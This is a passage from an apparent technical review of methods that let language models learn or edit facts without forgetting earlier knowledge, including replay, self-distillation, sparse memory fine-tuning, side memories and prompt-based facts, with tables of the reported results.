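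Text from another model's training data worked equally well with the penalty. But when the researchers instead trained the model to predict the next word in that text, it forgot more than it did with no replay. They suggest that the model then had to learn an unfamiliar kind of text as well as Verilog. A developer who replays borrowed text should therefore use it to keep the model's predictions steady, not as new training material.

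Replay also allows faster training. In tests on small models, lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but the number of training steps rose in proportion, and very low rates helped little further. With replay, the models could train at a high learning rate without forgetting much. In most of the experiments, each replay batch was a quarter the size of the batch of new text, so replay added a moderate amount of computation.

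Marek and colleagues found that replay fails when a model has no spare capacity. They trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per weight, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. Even with replay, it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at its earlier material.

That limit should hardly matter for a few edits. The paper cites estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. Specifying one city out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so 100 edits take about 1,000 bits, which would fit in 500 weights even at the lower estimate. GPT-2 small has 117 million weights, so running out of room is a poor explanation for the knowledge it loses after 10 or 100 contradictions.

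Replay has two other weaknesses for edits. A random sample of text will mention very few of the facts a developer might want to protect, and some of it may repeat the answer the edit is meant to replace. A developer could filter out text that repeats the old answer, but covering obscure facts would take either a very large sample or prompts aimed at them. Marek and colleagues measured general scores and prediction error, mostly in models with at most 46 million weights, and did not count lost facts.

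Some developers of larger models already use replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting the open model Nemotron 3 Super on a training mixture that included some of its original post-training data and new text generated by the unmodified model.

### Self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues tested a similar penalty directly on facts. They first trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B for one pass on facts it already knew, so that it learned the question format. They froze a copy at that point as a "teacher", then trained the model on a mixture of known and unknown facts with this loss:

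total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × τ² × divergence(teacher, model)

The weight λ was 1. A temperature τ of 0.5 sharpened both sets of probabilities before the comparison. Unlike in anchoring, the penalty applied to the training questions themselves, including those about the new facts.

Accuracy on known facts kept out of the training fell about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 points under ordinary fine-tuning. The model still learned nearly as many new facts. Methods that restrict the weights rather than the outputs did much less well, even at their best settings:

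| Method | Held-out known facts right | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all weights | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty for moving any weight | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC, a larger penalty for weights that seem important | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

The benefit was similar in two models with 7 to 8 billion weights. When the researchers trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on the Alpaca instructions, self-distillation cut the drop in factual accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7, and the model followed instructions slightly better than after ordinary fine-tuning.

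The method requires running the frozen teacher once more on each batch, plus some tuning. A larger λ protected more old facts but slowed the learning of new ones. Results were worse when the teacher was frozen before the model had learned the question format or after several passes.

None of the new facts contradicted what the model had already learned, and facts that did would be harder for this method. Suppose an edit changes the location of Gazi University to Glasgow. If the teacher spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 cities, setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives Glasgow about 50 per cent and every other city about 0.05 per cent, so Glasgow is far ahead. If the teacher puts nearly all its probability on Ankara, the balance is about 63 per cent for Glasgow and 37 per cent for Ankara, and a small later change to the weights could make Ankara the most likely answer again.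 A developer could avoid this by leaving the edited questions out of the penalty, but then only the other questions in the mixture would provide protection.

Researchers also use the name self-distillation for SDFT, a different method that Idan Shenfeld and others introduced in 2026. Its teacher is a copy of the model with an expert's demonstration in its prompt. Kaplan and colleagues explain that this teacher passes on the new behavior, whereas the teacher in their own method preserves old knowledge. O'Neill and colleagues tried a form of distillation close to SDFT, and it preserved earlier facts less well than plain training on varied examples did.

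### Updating a few memory slots

Another approach is to confine an update to weights that other facts rarely use. Attempts to do this in ordinary models include neuron targeting and, in later direct weight editors, null-space projection and norm limits. These have had mixed success. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) instead start with a model designed to make confining updates easier.

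Their model starts with 1.3 billion weights and 22 feed-forward layers, one of which they replace with a memory layer. This layer has a million slots, each with its own key and value. For every fragment of text, the model performs four lookups and uses the 32 best-matching slots from each, so any one answer leaves most of the memory unused.

Training every slot that a new fact touches still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore score each slot i and train only the 500 with the highest scores:

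score(i) = share of this batch's lookups that use slot i × log((B + 1) ÷ (Bᵢ + 1))

B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and Bᵢ is the number of those batches that use slot i. A slot that gets 4 per cent of the current lookups but is used in all 1,000 ordinary batches scores zero. A slot that gets 2 per cent of the lookups and is used in only nine ordinary batches scores 0.02 × ln(1,001 ÷ 10), or about 0.09, so it is much more likely to be among the 500.

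They taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, one at a time. They measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions, with an F1 score that gives credit for words shared with the correct answer:

| Method | Fall in NaturalQuestions F1 |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

The sparse method taught the model the new facts at least as well as the other two methods did. It also caused less forgetting, partly because it used a different optimizer, but some of that advantage remained when all three methods used the same one.

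The 89 per cent loss also shows that a long series of narrow updates can severely reduce a model's performance on other questions, even when few of the updates contradict the model. The trivia facts were true, and the researchers hadn't chosen them to contradict the model, although some probably corrected wrong answers. Each batch consisted of paraphrases of a single fact, so paraphrasing alone doesn't prevent the damage.

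The main drawback of sparse memory is that it requires a model with a memory layer, which few models have. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) tried adding memory to an existing model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, by replacing three of its feed-forward layers with memory layers and discarding the replaced layers' weights. This immediately made the model worse, so they had to train the new layers on thousands of general conversations before teaching it any facts.

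After this repair, sparse updates learned trivia faster than full fine-tuning and did less harm on other tests. But feed-forward layers in the middle of a network play a large part in recalling facts, so the conversion itself could erase facts that general conversation doesn't restore. That initial loss could offset the reduced damage from later updates.

### Leaving the original weights alone

Side memories keep edits outside the original weights. GRACE stores edits in a lookup table and uses an entry when the model's internal state is close enough to the one saved with that edit. WISE trains a separate copy of one feed-forward weight matrix. O'Neill and colleagues note that WISE gives different batches of edits partly separate weights, then merges those weights.

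Storing edits in a separate memory protects the original weights completely, but the system then needs a rule to decide whether a question concerns an edit. If the rule is too strict, the edit won't apply to new wordings, and if it is too loose, unrelated questions will get answers from the edited memory. In the stricter tests by Yang and colleagues, almost none of GRACE's edits worked, and Llama-3-8b failed most unrelated questions after editing with WISE.

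The simplest alternative to editing a model's weights is to put the new fact in the prompt. The original Qwen3-4B correctly answered 4 per cent of O'Neill and colleagues' questions about invented facts without the fact in its prompt, and 91 per cent with it. The 91 per cent figure comes from lenient grading, which accepts an answer that states the fact without drawing the required conclusion. Most of the facts conflicted with general knowledge, so a model can evidently use such facts when they are in its prompt.

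Editing the weights can also make this alternative less effective, because the edited model may be worse at reasoning from facts in its prompt. In another test with stricter grading, Qwen3-4B had to reason from invented facts supplied in the prompt, and it answered 83.3 per cent of the questions correctly. After O'Neill and colleagues trained it on 20 other facts with varied examples, it answered 73.9 per cent correctly.

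Adding text to a prompt also has side effects, such as the repetition that lowered the unedited GPT-J's score on CounterFact+, but they last only while that text is there. GPT-J is an old model, and newer ones may be less prone to this.

Long prompts are also slower and more expensive. A thousand facts of 20 tokens each would add 20,000 tokens to every question. Retrieval avoids this by searching a store of facts and adding only the most relevant ones to the prompt. But Goyal and colleagues point out that retrieval depends on the quality of the search and makes the system slower and more complicated. Thede and colleagues found that the search made more mistakes as the store filled up. When the search misses a fact, the user gets the model's old answer, but correcting the search can fix this without risking the model's other knowledge.

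### Keeping both answers

Clemente and colleagues recommend keeping both versions of a fact. For example, a developer might train a model on the statement that astronomers counted Pluto as a planet until 2006 and have classed it as a dwarf planet since then. This specifies when the old answer applied, without contradicting it. They suggest this for future work and don't test it in the paper.

The work of O'Neill and colleagues provides some indirect support, because some of their varied examples contrasted old and new beliefs. However, those contrasts may have contributed little to the benefit.

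Dates also may not be enough. The same question with and without a date probably produces similar keys. If their overlap is 0.9, the linear memory predicts that training on the dated version moves the undated answer by 90 per cent of the error. McCloskey and Cohen's network had an input signal, a bit like a date, for which word list to use, but it still lost the first list when it learned the second.

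Training on both dated versions together should work better, because the model can then fit both only by using the date. This requires more training text and reliable dates. Most users who give no date would want the current answer, so the developer still has to make a contradicting update to replace the model's default answer.

### The remedies side by side

The rows below use different models and measures, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

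| Remedy and source | Model | What the researchers measured | Without it | With it | Did the updates contradict the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction detector, Clemente and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Statements sorted correctly | 33% by guessing | 94.7% to 98.3% | Some did; no training followed |
| Popular anchors, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Known facts flipped by 100 CounterFact edits | 89.9% | 72.1% | Yes |
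| Self-generated replay, Marek and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | General test scores after learning Verilog | Clear fall | Almost no fall | No |
| Self-distillation, Kaplan and colleagues | Qwen 2.5-1.5B | Fall in accuracy on known facts | 15 points | 2 points | No |
| Sparse memory, Lin and colleagues | 1.3-billion-weight model | Fall in NaturalQuestions F1 | 89% | 11% | Not by design |
| Varied examples, O'Neill and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Questions about earlier invented facts right | 1% | 46% | Mostly conflicted with general knowledge |
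| GRACE, tested by Yang and colleagues | Three models | Unrelated answers unchanged after 1,000 edits | About 4% with other editors | 100%, but about 2% of edits worked | Unclear |
| Fact in the prompt, O'Neill and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Questions about the new fact right | 4% | 91% | Mostly conflicted with general knowledge |

Only the anchoring test measures how many unrelated facts a model lost to counterfactual edits, and it shows one of the smallest improvements. This could mean anchoring is a weak remedy, or that damage from edits contradicting what the model knows is harder to prevent. Running self-distillation on the same 100 CounterFact edits, and reporting edit success alongside the flip rate, would help show which explanation is right.
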